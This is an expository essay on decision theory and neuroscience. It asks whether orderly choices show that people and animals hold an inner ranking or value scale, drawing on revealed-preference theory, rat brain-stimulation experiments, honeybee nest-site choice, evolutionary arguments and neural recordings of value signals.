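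Israel Kirzner objected that some rationality remained in Becker's model. According to Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, part of Kirzner's complaint was that Becker's consumers take prices as given. This is a fair objection to calling the whole market irrational, but it doesn't show that consumers mentally rank apples and oranges.

So orderly demand in a market is very weak evidence that each shopper has an ordering. The same caution applies to the average choices of Katzen and colleagues' worms. Becker's argument does much less to explain orderly choices by one individual, such as those of the Dutch participants in Choi and colleagues' experiment.

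Experimenters can use random choice as a rival hypothesis to rational choice. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2011) surveys six experiments that did this, and criticizes economists who defend their theory by saying only that people behave "as if" they were rational. If a crowd behaves as if it were rational and also as if it chose at random, "as if" claims give no reason to prefer either account of what its members do.

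### Several rankings and second-best wines

A person whose choices fit no single ranking might be using several. Suppose Dev takes coffee when the machine has coffee, tea and juice. When one of the drinks runs out, he takes tea over coffee, juice over tea, and coffee over juice. Two rankings cover all four choices:

1. coffee, tea, juice
2. juice, tea, coffee

The first ranking fits his choice of coffee from the full menu and his choice of coffee over juice. The second fits his other two choices.

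Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, proved that if someone takes one option from every menu that N options can make, N − 1 rankings are always enough to cover the choices. The rankings can be built from any option that the person doesn't take from the full menu, such as tea in Dev's case. That option goes second in every ranking, and each of the other options goes first in one ranking. When Dev takes coffee or juice, the ranking with that drink first fits his choice. When he takes tea, some other drink must be missing from the menu, so the ranking with the missing drink first fits.

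A theory that allows N − 1 rankings therefore rules out no pattern of choices. Kalai and colleagues also show that as N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls towards zero. Finding that two rankings cover someone's choices among twenty options would be informative, but finding that nineteen do would not.

Even when a few rankings can account for a person's choices, the person may use a different number. Consider a diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine. From wines at 10, 14 and 18 euros she takes the one at 14, but if the cheapest has run out she takes the one at 18. Her choices break the weak axiom, and with eight wines it takes three rankings for each choice to be the top available wine in at least one of them. But she uses only one ranking, from cheapest to most expensive, and takes the second available wine on it.

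An observer would infer three rankings from the woman's choices, though she uses only one. An observer can also infer too few. Another diner orders the tastiest dish if it scores at least 7 out of 10 for taste, and otherwise orders the cheapest. He uses two rankings, one by taste and one by price. But if there are no ties, a single ranking fits all his choices, with the dishes that score 7 or more at the top, tastiest first, and the rest below them, cheapest first.

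### Beliefs and desires from the same bets

Philosophers face a similar problem when they try to infer someone's beliefs and desires from their preferences among bets. Representation theorems, such as the one the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, seem to make this possible. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then they maximize expected utility under exactly one assignment of probabilities and one utility function, except that the function's zero and unit can be chosen freely.

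But other assignments of belief fit the same choices if we give up the rule that people maximize expected utility. Suppose Ana's bets suggest that she gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4. We could instead say that her degrees of belief are the squares of these, 0.36 and 0.16, and that she weights each outcome by the square root of her degree of belief. These beliefs break the laws of probability because they don't add up to 1, but with this weighting she accepts the same bets.

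Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, concludes that being representable as having certain probabilities isn't the same as having them. The claim that 0.6 is really in Ana's mind needs a further argument, perhaps from simplicity.

In this example the two descriptions may differ only in notation, much as we can give a square's size by its side or its area. *Realism and representations in decision theory* asks when two representations describe different psychologies and when they describe the same one in different ways. Ben and Carla differ in more than notation, because Carla performs an addition that Ben doesn't, and Ben may reject a warm drink without finding out whether it is sweet.

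Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject two common uses of representation theorems: to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are, and to show why people should obey the laws of probability and maximize expected utility. A problem with the first use is that the theorems assign no beliefs or utilities to people whose preferences break the axioms. Most people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment had such preferences, but they surely had beliefs and utilities.

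Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, defends a stronger claim by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis argued that even if we knew every choice a person ever made and everything they ever sensed, radically different systems of belief and desire would fit that evidence. He concluded that we also need limits on which beliefs and desires a person can have at all. Elliott argues that representation theorems don't contradict Lewis, even though they derive a single system from choices alone, because they represent choices in a way that he does not.

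A camera can record Ana pressing a button, but it can't record that she is betting on the machine having coffee. If we describe the press as a bet, we assume that she sees it as one, which is already a claim about what she believes.

### One ranking and disorderly choices

Cyclic choices don't show that a chooser lacks an inner ranking either. Suppose Ana always ranks coffee above tea and tea above juice. When a vending machine has tea in stock, its display lists the drinks by name, and she picks the one she ranks highest. When it has only coffee and juice, a large picture of orange juice fills the display and she doesn't notice the coffee. She therefore takes coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, even though her ranking never changes and she always takes the best drink she notices.

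If we can assume anything about what people notice, any ranking fits any choices, because we can claim that a person noticed only the option they chose. In "Revealed Attention" (2012), the economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay limit such explanations. They assume that removing an option that someone doesn't notice doesn't change what else they notice. So if removing an option changes what a person chooses, they must have noticed that option. If they chose something else while it was available, they rank what they chose above it.

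Ana takes coffee when the machine has coffee, tea and juice. When the tea runs out, she switches to juice. She must therefore have noticed the tea when all three drinks were there, and since she took coffee, she ranks coffee above tea. Her choices reveal nothing more about her ranking. Three of the six possible rankings put coffee above tea, including one with juice at the top, and each fits her choices if she overlooked certain drinks.

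A chooser can also see every option without seeing which are better. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, assumes that choosers find it harder to perceive their own preferences as the menu grows. In his example, four options have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Offered all four, the chooser can tell only that the option with utility 0 is worse than the others, and might take any of the other three. Without that option, the chooser can tell that the best of the three is better than the other two, and always takes it. Adding an option that the chooser would never take can therefore lead to a worse choice, even though the chooser's ranking of the options stays the same.

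### What response times add

Processes that produce the same choices may take different amounts of time. Suppose Carla decides more slowly when two totals are close, as people often do when options are nearly equal in value, and Ben spends about a second on each of his questions.

| Choice between | Gap in Carla's points | Questions Ben needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cola and black coffee | 3 | 1 |
| Cola and hot chocolate | 2 | 1 |
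| Iced water and black coffee | 2 | 1 |
| Iced water and hot chocolate | 1 | 1 |
| Cola and iced water | 1 | 2 |
| Hot chocolate and black coffee | 1 | 2 |

The choice between iced water and hot chocolate is the best test, because it should be one of Carla's slowest and one of Ben's fastest. But the test relies on both assumptions about timing. If Carla takes the same time over every pair, we can't learn anything about the gaps from her times.

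In "Time Will Tell" (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer used response times for a different purpose, to recover a person's ranking from noisy choices. The option a person chooses more often can be the one they rank lower. Suppose Ana finds coffee better than tea by 1 unit of utility on 60 mornings out of 100, and tea better than coffee by 3 units on the other 40. She chooses coffee more often, but on average she finds tea better by (40 × 3 − 60 × 1)/100 = 0.6 units.

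Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that the noise is symmetric. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer don't need that assumption if people choose faster when the difference in utility is larger. In the example, Ana's 40 choices of tea would all be quicker than her 60 choices of coffee, so we couldn't safely infer from the 60% that she prefers coffee.

Their test sets a time limit and counts how often she has chosen each drink within it. If coffee is ahead at every possible limit, she ranks coffee higher on average. Here is part of a record that would pass:

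| Time limit | Coffee chosen | Tea chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 25 | 10 |
| 2 seconds | 45 | 28 |
| None | 60 | 40 |

The test relies on a time limit corresponding to a minimum difference in utility. If coffee leads at every limit, then for a difference of any size, Ana more often finds coffee better by at least that amount than she finds tea better by at least that amount. The average difference must then favour coffee. If neither drink leads at every limit, as in the 60 and 40 example, the test is inconclusive.

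The method makes several assumptions about process:

- On each occasion, a difference in utility arises in the chooser and its sign determines the choice.
- These differences average out to the difference between two fixed utilities.
- The time falls as the size of the difference grows, in the same way whichever option wins.

The last assumption would fail if Ana's finger rested near the coffee button, since she would choose coffee faster for reasons unrelated to how much she likes it. If the assumptions are right, the method recovers her ranking from noisy choices, but it can't show that she compares utilities. With only two drinks, we can fit any record by giving each fast choice a large difference in utility and each slow choice a small one. The method may also assign a ranking to a person who presses buttons by habit.

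### Where people look

Ben's and Carla's procedures also need different information. Ben has to know the temperature of every drink but the sweetness of only the ones he hasn't dropped, while Carla needs both facts about every drink to work out her totals. If the kiosk put each fact under a flap, an observer could see which flaps each of them lifted.

In a 1976 experiment of this kind, John Payne had people choose among apartments by uncovering facts such as the rent and the noise level. When there were two apartments, people tended to look up the same amount about each. With more apartments, they often dropped some after learning only a little about them, which is more like Ben's procedure. One person may therefore use different processes for small and large menus.

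The order in which people look at information can also affect what they choose. In *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice* (2017), Crystal Reeck, Daniel Wall and Eric Johnson studied choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Some participants compared the two amounts and compared the two delays. Others looked at the amount and delay of one payment, then at those of the other. The first group was more patient, and became more so when the experimenters made comparing in this way easier. This is better evidence about process than a correlation would be, because changing how people looked also changed their choices.

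Where people look still doesn't show what they compute from what they see. Carla could look at all the temperatures first and award her points for cold, then look at the sweetness and add the rest. She could even stop once she knows that one drink is cold and another is warm, because sweetness can't earn the warm one enough points to match the cold one. Her looking would then match Ben's exactly.

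### What noise can hide

More data about the same person can also help to separate a stable ranking from a shifting one. O'Donoghue and colleagues first compared the share of people in each experiment who chose the safer option with the share whose valuations favoured it. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, stable preferences could produce half of all possible combinations of these two shares, so the shares alone can't reveal many kinds of instability.

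Their sharper test compared each person's choices with that person's own valuations. People tended to look more cautious in their choices than in their valuations when the options were a sure amount and a two-outcome gamble, but less cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. Neither a general preference for safety when choosing nor a general tendency to overprice risky bets would explain both results.

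More than one process could still explain these findings. People may construct a preference in response to each question, as Slovic thinks. Or they may have stable preferences but perceive the amounts and chances imprecisely, so that their errors are biased in different directions in different tasks. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume in their tests that neither procedure introduces such a bias. They cite two other papers from 2026 that assume stable preferences and biased perception, and the experiments in those papers fit that account.

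### Simplicity and prediction

Any set of data has more than one possible explanation, but scientists still choose between theories. They can prefer the simpler one, or fit each theory to some of the data and see which better predicts the rest. An economist could compare theories of Ben's and Carla's choices in the same way.

Prediction does help when the theories disagree about new cases. An economist who had seen only paid drinks could not tell Carla from Ben. Once the kiosk gave some drinks away, Carla would take a free hot chocolate over iced water, but she would still buy the water rather than take a free black coffee. These choices would rule out every checklist that uses only "cold?", "sweet?" and "free?". A defender of checklists would have to say that she asks the strange second question about drinks whose only good property is being cold or being free. We can reasonably reject this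 unless she shows other signs of sorting drinks that way. So choices can count against a process if we make plausible assumptions about which properties people notice.

Simplicity is less reliable, because the simplest summary of the choices may describe a process that nobody goes through. For example, a utility function with one parameter fits the average purchases of Becker's random shoppers, and it would continue to predict those averages well at new prices. Yet no shopper maximizes it, as anyone could discover by following a single shopper for a few weeks.

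Which theory is simpler can also depend on what we count. Ben's procedure is simpler in that it needs no numbers. But Carla's is easier to extend to free drinks, because she needs only one more number, while a checklist that matched her choices would need new and stranger questions.

A better test is to change something that affects one process and not the other, like moving the buttons on Ana's machine. If Ana overlooks the coffee because of the picture of juice, showing her a plain list should end the cycle. If Ben rules out warm drinks before he thinks about sweetness, hiding how sweet the warm drinks are shouldn't slow him down when a cold one is on sale, but it should slow Carla down if she always works out every total.

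## Arguments from orderly choice to an inner scale

A checklist, a habit or a crowd of random shoppers can produce orderly choices, so order does not prove that anything inside a chooser ranks the options. Some scientists have nevertheless argued that orderly choosers must have an inner scale. Others infer one from the limits of the body or from what natural selection would favour. An argument of this kind could show that a scale is necessary, likely or merely possible, and its defenders sometimes claim more than it supports.

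### Sugar or electricity

Rats will work for pulses of electricity to certain parts of the brain, and some will miss their only meal of the day to get them. Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, asked how a rat compares this stimulation with a natural reward. They held that a chooser can be orderly only if it rates everything it might pursue "on a single, common dimension". In *Shizgal and Conover's 'Orderly choice' argument and evidence* (2013), Spurrett sets out the reasoning, which comes to this:

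1. Orderly choice is possible.
2. Orderly choice is possible only if the chooser represents the utility of all competing resources on one dimension.
3. So the chooser represents the utility of all competing resources on one dimension.

The conclusion follows, so the dispute is about the second premise. That premise depends on what "orderly" means, and the experiments make this clearer.

Each rat had an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a tube leading into its mouth and another draining its stomach. When it touched one empty spout, a pump squirted concentrated sugar solution into its mouth, and when it touched the other, it received a train of electrical pulses through the electrode. This made the two rewards as alike as possible, since either took only one touch and the drain kept the sugar from filling the rat up. The sugar stayed the same, while the number of pulses in a train changed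 from one two-minute trial to the next.

One rat chose the sugar almost every time when the trains of stimulation pulses were short, and switched to the stimulation when they were long. It chose the two about equally often at 43 pulses. The rat worked for trains of 34 and 38 pulses when there was no sugar, but passed them up when there was. Its response to a train therefore depended on what it would have to give up. If it had accepted any train above a certain strength, the sugar would have made no difference.

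In a second experiment, one spout delivered the sugar together with a 43-pulse train, and the other delivered stimulation alone. The rat had given up the sugar alone for about 48 pulses, but it took about 68 to make it give up the combination. Conover and Shizgal concluded in the original report, *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation* (1994), that rats can evaluate the two rewards in a common system of measurement and combine them. Shizgal adds, in a later chapter also called *On the neural computation of utility*, that five of six rats preferred the combination to the same stimulation alone.

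Spurrett describes the rats as valuing a combination at approximately the sum of its parts. The numbers are compatible with this but don't establish it, because pulses are not units of value. If every pulse were worth the same, a combination worth the sum of its parts would have matched a train of 48 + 43 = 91 pulses, but it matched one of only 68. If instead the first 23 pulses of any train are worth nothing and each later one is worth 1, the sugar is worth 25 and the added train 20, and their sum, 45, is the value of a 68-pulse train. The experiment shows that sugar and stimulation together are worth more to the rat than either alone, and roughly how much stimulation alone is worth as much as the combination.

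### Does order require a scale?

Shizgal (1997), in *Neural basis of utility estimation*, begins with Jacob Horner, a character in a John Barth novel who cares so little about consequences that he spends a night on a station bench, unable to decide where to go. A therapist gives him rules to help him act, such as taking whatever comes first in the alphabet. Shizgal contrasts Horner with animals, which do seem to care about consequences. But if "orderly" only means that choices fit a ranking, Horner is a counterexample to the second premise. Following the alphabet rule at Ana's machine, he would take coffee over juice and juice over tea every day without estimating how good the drinks are.

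Shizgal and Conover can reply that their rats were orderly in a more demanding way. The rats' choices depended on the amount of each reward, on what they would forgo, and on which rewards were bundled together, whereas choices made by an alphabetical rule depend on none of these.

Even so, a rat could make all of these choices without a scale. It could have a separate threshold for each alternative, choosing the stimulation when it exceeds 25 pulses if the other spout gives nothing, 43 if it gives sugar, and 65 if it gives the combination. These thresholds would reproduce the main pattern in both experiments, and none of them is a value for sugar that the rat could use in any other choice.

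This explanation becomes clumsy as the number of rewards grows. Ten rewards make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and each pair needs its own threshold, whereas a scale needs only one value per reward. The two explanations also differ in what they predict. Suppose a rat likes sugar as much as 43 pulses and salt water as much as 38. If it uses one scale and its needs haven't changed, it should choose sugar over salt water the first time it gets the choice. Separate thresholds give no prediction for a new pair. The experiments that Shizgal and Conover describe did not test the single-scale prediction, because each taste competed only with stimulation.

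Shizgal defends the premise by arguing that an animal must reduce two signals to quantities on a common dimension before it can select the larger. That is true, but it does not show that the rat selects the larger of two signals, which is the point in dispute. He is more careful elsewhere in the same paper, where he says that the rats behaved "as if" they had picked the larger reward, that utilities are inferred from choices, and that he is assuming the brain represents them.

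The evidence also doesn't show that rats make all their choices on one scale. The rats chose among tastes and stimulation. Rats in the wild also have to choose between feeding and sleeping, or between staying in the nest and going out where there are predators. A rat could compare foods on one scale and still make these larger choices in some other way.

Shizgal and Conover have a better argument, based on further experiments on the rats' needs. When they depleted rats of sodium, the rats gave up stimulation to get salt water, but worked for stimulation alone much as before. In another experiment, they closed the stomach drain so that the sugar solution built up inside the rat. By the end of a 30-minute session, one rat no longer preferred sugar plus stimulation to stimulation alone, and two others had come to prefer stimulation alone. Again, the value of stimulation alone hardly changed.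 Shizgal and Conover infer that the brain first adjusts the value of each taste to the body's needs, then converts the result into a signal that carries only how good the taste is. The electrode would act at this later stage, where salt and sugar produce the same kind of signal.

This would explain why such a crude intervention can reward a rat. An electrode fires many neighbouring neurons at once, in a rigid rhythm. If the reward signal depended on which neurons fired and when, the electrode would scramble it, much as gross stimulation of the auditory nerve produces noise. But the electrode could still imitate a signal that depended only on the total amount of firing. Reward does seem to depend on the total. In the model Shizgal defends, a hundred neurons firing ten times each produce the same reward as twenty firing fifty times each.

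These experiments test how the mechanism responds to interference, so they are better evidence of a scale than orderly choice alone. But their results are not all consistent. Severe food restriction makes rats work for weaker stimulation, which is surprising if hunger acts before the stage that the electrode reaches. Shizgal acknowledges the problem and suggests that hunger may make animals keener on rewards in general.

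A rat that compared food and water on a common scale would also have to value additional food less as it ate and additional water less as it drank. When rats have a limited number of lever presses to divide between the two, changing how many presses each requires makes little difference to how much of each they obtain, because no amount of water can make up for a lack of food.

The combined evidence makes it likely that these rats had a common measure for stimulation and the tastes they were offered. It doesn't show that orderly choice requires such a measure, or that a rat applies it to everything it does.

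### One body, many actions

A second argument starts from the body. Ana's finger can press only one button at a time, and a dog's hind leg can scratch or hold the dog up but can't do both. The British physiologist Charles Sherrington called the nerve pathway that competing reflexes have to share the "final common path". In 1975 the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly extended the idea from reflexes to whole activities, such as feeding and courtship, in "The Behavioural Final Common Path". As an argument for an inner scale, it runs roughly as follows:

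1. Many actions need the same muscles, so an animal can't perform them together.
2. Something must therefore settle which action gets the muscles.
3. It can do this only by comparing the actions on one dimension.
4. So the animal has a single scale on which its possible actions compete.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie gave a version of this argument in 1992, in a passage that Spurrett quotes. Ainslie pointed out that an organism has limited means of expression, perhaps only a single channel of attention. If something definite determines which of its possible behaviours it selects, he wrote, "there must be a means of comparing them along a common dimension".

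The first premise is true, and it covers more than obvious clashes. An animal often has to hold back parts of its body that play no direct role in what it is doing. Spurrett notes, for example, that someone who reaches on tiptoe for a high shelf has to contract many muscles while relaxing others.

The third premise is much weaker, because a rule can pick a winner at a bottleneck without using a scale. At a one-lane bridge, the first car to arrive can go first, or cars from the north can always have priority. Either rule prevents a collision without comparing how much the journeys matter. Sherrington's own experiments also illustrate this. In dogs whose spinal cords he had cut off from the brain, reflexes still competed for the leg without both controlling it at once. He thought the outcome depended on factors such as the strength of each stimulus, fatigue and the kind of reflex, with responses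 to painful stimuli tending to win. The hormone that stops the sea slug from eating its eggs settles a conflict even more simply.

A defender can reply that two signals still have to meet somewhere, and that the one that gets through must be stronger. This gives us a single dimension, but if "stronger" only means that the signal got through, we learn no more than we did from Reid's opponents, who called the winning motive the strongest. If the defender means some other measure of strength, such as a rate of firing, it need not be related to value. When Ana presses the leftmost lit button by habit, the signal for that button may well be the strongest, but because of the drink's position rather than its value to her.

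### How a swarm picks a home

Honeybees show how a group can choose one good option without any member ranking the options. When a colony outgrows its hive, the queen leaves with thousands of workers. This swarm has only one queen, so it has to settle on one new home. A few hundred scouts search for hollow trees and other cavities. A scout that finds one returns and dances to indicate its location, usually for longer if the site is better. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and dance for it themselves if they find it good enough. Each scout dances less after each return trip and eventually stops. When enough scouts are at one site at the same time, they go back and prepare the swarm to fly there.

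Individual honeybee scouts are poor judges of nest sites. Two that have seen the same cavity may dance for it for very different lengths of time, and few scouts visit more than one site. But the biologists Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman reported in 2001 that swarms offered one excellent nest box and four mediocre ones chose the excellent one in four out of five trials.

Small differences in dancing are enough for this, because recruitment multiplies them. Suppose ten scouts are dancing for each of two sites. Each scout for the better site attracts an average of 1.5 new dancers before it stops, while each scout for the other site attracts an average of one. After five rounds, the better site has about 76 dancers and the other still has ten. Some scouts will dance too long for the worse site and some too briefly for the better one, but these errors tend to cancel out.

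In this example, each scout turns the size of a cavity, the height of its entrance and other features into one quantity, the length of her dance, which someone who believes in a common currency could cite as support. The bees do need some information about quality to choose better than chance. But in the final step, the swarm chooses the first site to reach a fixed number of scouts, and nothing in that step compares the counts at different sites. The counts would also make an unstable ranking, because a mediocre site that scouts found early can be ahead of an excellent one for hours, and each site's count depends partly on how many scouts the other sites have drawn away.

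Spurrett (2009), in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?*, criticizes an argument common to several of these fields, that options must have values on a common scale to count as competing at all, and for a comparison to lead to a choice. He concludes that the argument fails in its strong form, and that we should therefore reconsider in what sense complex living things, including people, are agents. The swarm counts against both parts of the argument, because its possible homes compete for scouts although no bee compares them all, and the competition ends in a choice. It also illustrates his question about agency, because we can say that the swarm chose the best box even though the choice didn't happen in any one place in the swarm.

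Brains differ from swarms, and an animal may still compare values at its final common path. Spurrett calls such paths a natural place for preferences to operate, since circuits that already block incompatible movements could also select the more valuable one. His main evidence comes from recordings of neurons that control eye movements. But the existence of a final common path alone shows only that such a comparison is possible. To show that it is likely, we need a reason to think that the benefits of choosing by value would outweigh the drawbacks.

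### Why natural selection might supply a scale

The economist Arthur Robson offered such a reason in "Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?" (2001). He asked why animals would evolve something like a utility function instead of a fixed response to each situation. He answered that how much an outcome contributes to having offspring may stay the same for many generations, so natural selection can build it in. The chances of getting each outcome in the current situation may be new, so the individual has to learn them.

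Suppose a species lives on berries, nuts and grubs, which are worth 1, 3 and 5 units of reproductive success. Each bush yields one of the three with certain chances, so a bush is worth

1 × P(berry) + 3 × P(nut) + 5 × P(grub).

An animal may have to choose between a bush with an even chance of a berry or a nut and one with a 70% chance of a berry and a 30% chance of a grub. The first is worth 2 on average and the second 2.2. If chances come in steps of 10%, there are 66 possible kinds of bush, which make 2,145 pairs. Evolution could fix a response to each pair, but it would be far simpler to build in a value for each of the three foods and let the animal learn the chances. The animal could then also choose well between bushes that none of its ancestors ever saw.

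Robson's argument is a good one for building in the values of outcomes, but an animal can have these values without ranking the options it faces. Evolution could supply the three values as rewards that arrive after eating, and the animal could use them to strengthen its habits, as Hayden and Niv's actor–critic does. It would come to visit good bushes without comparing them. But habits are little help to an animal that has just learned that grubs have moved into a different bush. If it can predict what it will find there, it does better to work out what each bush is worth before choosing. So the argument makes an inner scale likely mainly for animals that meet new situations and can predict the results of their actions.

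Spurrett, in "The Descent of Preferences", makes a broader case, in which preferences are states that represent the values of the actions open to an animal. His argument has three steps:

1. An animal does better if it uses its body efficiently, getting more of what it needs at a lower cost.
2. This is often difficult, because actions have many kinds of cost and return, and the animal's needs keep changing.
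3. States that represent the net value of each action, and change with those needs, would help it choose better actions.

The second step is easy to underestimate. A trip to a waterhole may take time and energy and expose the animal to predators, but it may also provide water and perhaps a mate. The animal's own needs can be hard to detect too. Sweeteners trigger the receptors that detect sugar, and a sense of being too cold depends on receptors spread unevenly over the skin. A person's nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, and the lips have almost no cold receptors.

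Spurrett also explains why no concrete quantity, such as calories, could serve as the scale in general. An animal may be shortest of energy on one occasion, and of water, salt or time on another. A scale in calories would not help a well-fed animal dying of thirst. So the values must be more abstract than any single need, like the economists' utility.

Spurrett claims only that preferences could make choice more efficient, which he presents as weaker than Shizgal and Conover's claim that orderly choice must involve values on a common scale. He expects selection to produce preferences when parts of the body have alternative uses, the relevant conditions are hard to discern, the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and evolution can reach a suitable design from what is already there. These conditions turn a claim about what is possible into a prediction about which animals are likely to have preferences.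 In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett adds that states representing the world are not worth having unless something also sets priorities among the things an animal can do.

### Robots and fixed priorities

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines that moved around well without an inner scale. One of them, Allen, had a control system made of layers. The lowest layer steered it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places its sensors detected. A higher layer could override a lower one, but no part of the robot scored the possible actions. Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need representations, because the world is its own best representation and a robot can look again whenever it needs to know something. Critics of representation also warn that a machine that has to consult a detailed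 inner model before moving will be too slow.

Spurrett agrees that such machines and animals are possible, and asks how efficient they are. A robot can look again to find out where a wall is, but it can't see how much it needs to recharge compared with how much it needs to finish its work. The value of an action depends on the agent's needs, so the agent can't find it by looking at the environment. Values also don't have to slow an animal down much, since a value can be a single extra quantity attached to an action the animal is already preparing.

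Kim Sterelny raises a harder objection in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). He thinks animals need elaborate ways of tracking the outside world because other creatures hide and deceive. Signals from inside the body, such as hunger and thirst, face no comparable deception, so they should be reliable. An animal could then manage with a fixed hierarchy of motives, such as escaping first, drinking second and eating third. If Sterelny is right, we can explain the order in most animals' behaviour without supposing that they have preferences.

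Spurrett replies that honest signals can still be hard to combine, as with temperature, and that parasites and even an animal's own genes can have conflicting interests inside one body. He also argues that a hierarchy leaves a lot undecided, because an animal in the mood to eat still has to pick a food, and whether it should stop eating and flee depends on what it would gain and lose.

He objects mainly that an animal with a fixed hierarchy misses worthwhile trade-offs. Suppose an animal always puts water before food. It is barely thirsty, so another drink is worth 1 unit to it, while a rich patch of food nearby is worth 20. It drinks anyway and ends up 19 units worse off than if it had eaten. It would do the same however good the food was, because in a strict hierarchy no amount of a lower good can outweigh any amount of a higher one.

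Sterelny could soften the hierarchy by adding thresholds. If thirst took priority only once it passed a certain level, the animal would go for the food in this case and still drink when it had to. Such a rule would recover much of the loss without putting food and water on a common scale, and it might use less energy than a full comparison. If a full comparison brought an animal 5% more food but the extra brain tissue used up 6%, selection would favour the rule. Spurrett accepts that energy demands like these matter, so he makes his prediction conditional. He also thinks that he and Sterelny may disagree less than it seems. If "drives" represent how strong each need is, and the animal acts on the strongest, they function much like preferences.

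Neither side can settle this by reasoning alone, because the answer depends on the benefits and drawbacks of finer comparisons for each species. The efficiency argument makes it likely that some animals, particularly those with varied diets, changing needs and flexible bodies, have inner orderings of some of their options.

### Preferences that cover only part of life

If only efficiency mattered, animals would accurately value everything they could do on a single scale. Spurrett concedes that no animal does this, and gives several reasons why.

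Nerve cells have a limited range of firing rates, so they tend to encode quantities relative to a shifting baseline. Suppose a brain represents each option's value as a share of the total on offer. Two fruits worth 10 and 8 then get 10/18 and 8/18, a difference of 0.11. If a third fruit worth 6 is added, the first two get 10/24 and 8/24, and the difference falls to 0.08. Their order is unchanged, but with a smaller gap, random noise will more often lead the animal to take the worse of the two.

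Another reason is that comparing everything with everything takes too long. An animal may decide between foraging and resting before it compares particular foods, or flee whenever danger passes a certain level without weighing what it leaves behind. Very hungry animals often take risks that well-fed ones avoid, so switches between activities can depend on what the animal stands to gain or lose. But a movable threshold could produce the same behavior, so it doesn't show that the animal ranks fleeing and every kind of food on one scale. Some actions may bypass evaluation altogether, such as feeding in newborns, which would be in danger if they had to try out alternatives.

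Spurrett also doubts that a brain keeps its preferences in one central register. Attention works faster with its own rough copy of what matters, and different copies can conflict. For example, someone who has given up a drug may still find their eyes drawn to things associated with it.

An omnivore could rank only its foods and use cruder rules to switch between eating and other activities. It could then choose among berries, nuts and grubs as consistently as Shizgal and Conover's rats chose between sugar and stimulation. But if it stopped eating to sleep, there might be no fact about how much it valued sleep compared with the next berry.

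## Value signals recorded in the brain

An omnivore that ranks its foods on one scale should have brain activity that varies with how much it values each food. Neuroscientists have looked for such activity since the late 1990s, mostly in two neighbouring frontal areas: the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), just above the eyes, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), nearer the midline. They have found a great deal of it, but they still disagree about whether it is a ranking that determines choices or something else that correlates with such a ranking.

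### From choices to neurons

To look for value in the brain, an experimenter first uses choices to put a number on it. Suppose a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple juice, but chooses four drops of apple over one of grape. When offered three drops of apple or one of grape, it chooses each about equally often. One drop of grape is then worth three of apple, so the experimenter can express every offer in drops of apple juice and check whether a neuron's firing varies with these values from trial to trial. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* calls the arrival of such experiments a turning point for the field.

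Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported the best-known experiment of this kind in 2006, with recordings from 931 neurons in the OFC of monkeys choosing between juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe the three kinds of cell it revealed. With the exchange rate above, the cells would follow these quantities:

| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value cell for grape | Chosen value cell | Taste cell |
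|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape, 1 apple | grape | 3 | 3 | grape |
| 1 grape, 6 apple | apple | 3 | 6 | apple |
| 2 grape, 3 apple | grape | 6 | 6 | grape |

These three quantities explained the neurons' activity better than many others the researchers tested, including the difference between the two values and their sum. The activity also stayed the same when the juices swapped sides or the monkey had to move its eyes the other way. A state that registered only how far left each option was, like the one behind Ana's button habit, would have changed when the juices swapped sides.

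Offer value cells are the best candidates for an ordering in the brain, because they carry information about an option whether or not the monkey chooses it. A chosen value cell can't produce a ranking of two options, because its activity already depends on which one the monkey chooses.

### Delays and lotteries

Similar experiments with people rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses blood oxygen as a stand-in for the activity of large numbers of neurons. In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher scanned ten people who repeatedly chose between 20 dollars now and a larger sum later. They fitted each person's choices with a more general version of the hyperbolic formula,

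value = amount / (1 + k × delay),

where a higher k means less patience. For someone with a k of 0.01 per day, 40 dollars in 30 days is worth 40/1.3, or about 31 dollars, so they wait. For someone with a k of 0.05 it is worth only 16, so they take the 20 dollars.

Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex tracked these personal values. Kable and Glimcher also estimated each person's discounting from the scans, and the estimates resembled the discounting in that person's choices. These results are more informative than finding that the brain responds to money, because two people looking at the same offer showed different activity if they differed in patience.

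Dopamine responses also match monkeys' choices under risk. In 2014, William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz used lotteries to measure monkeys' utility for juice. They found the certain amount that a monkey valued as much as an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml. They assigned that amount a utility halfway between those of the two prizes, then repeated the procedure between that amount and each prize. The resulting utility curve was steepest in the middle. They then gave the monkeys lotteries with two prizes 0.3 ml apart, set low, in the middle or high on the curve. The better prize was always 0.15 ml above the lottery's average, but dopamine neurons responded most strongly to it in the middle, where an extra 0.15 ml adds the most utility.

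A curve measured from choices predicted how neurons would respond when juice arrived. But this response came too late to influence the choice, which had already been made.

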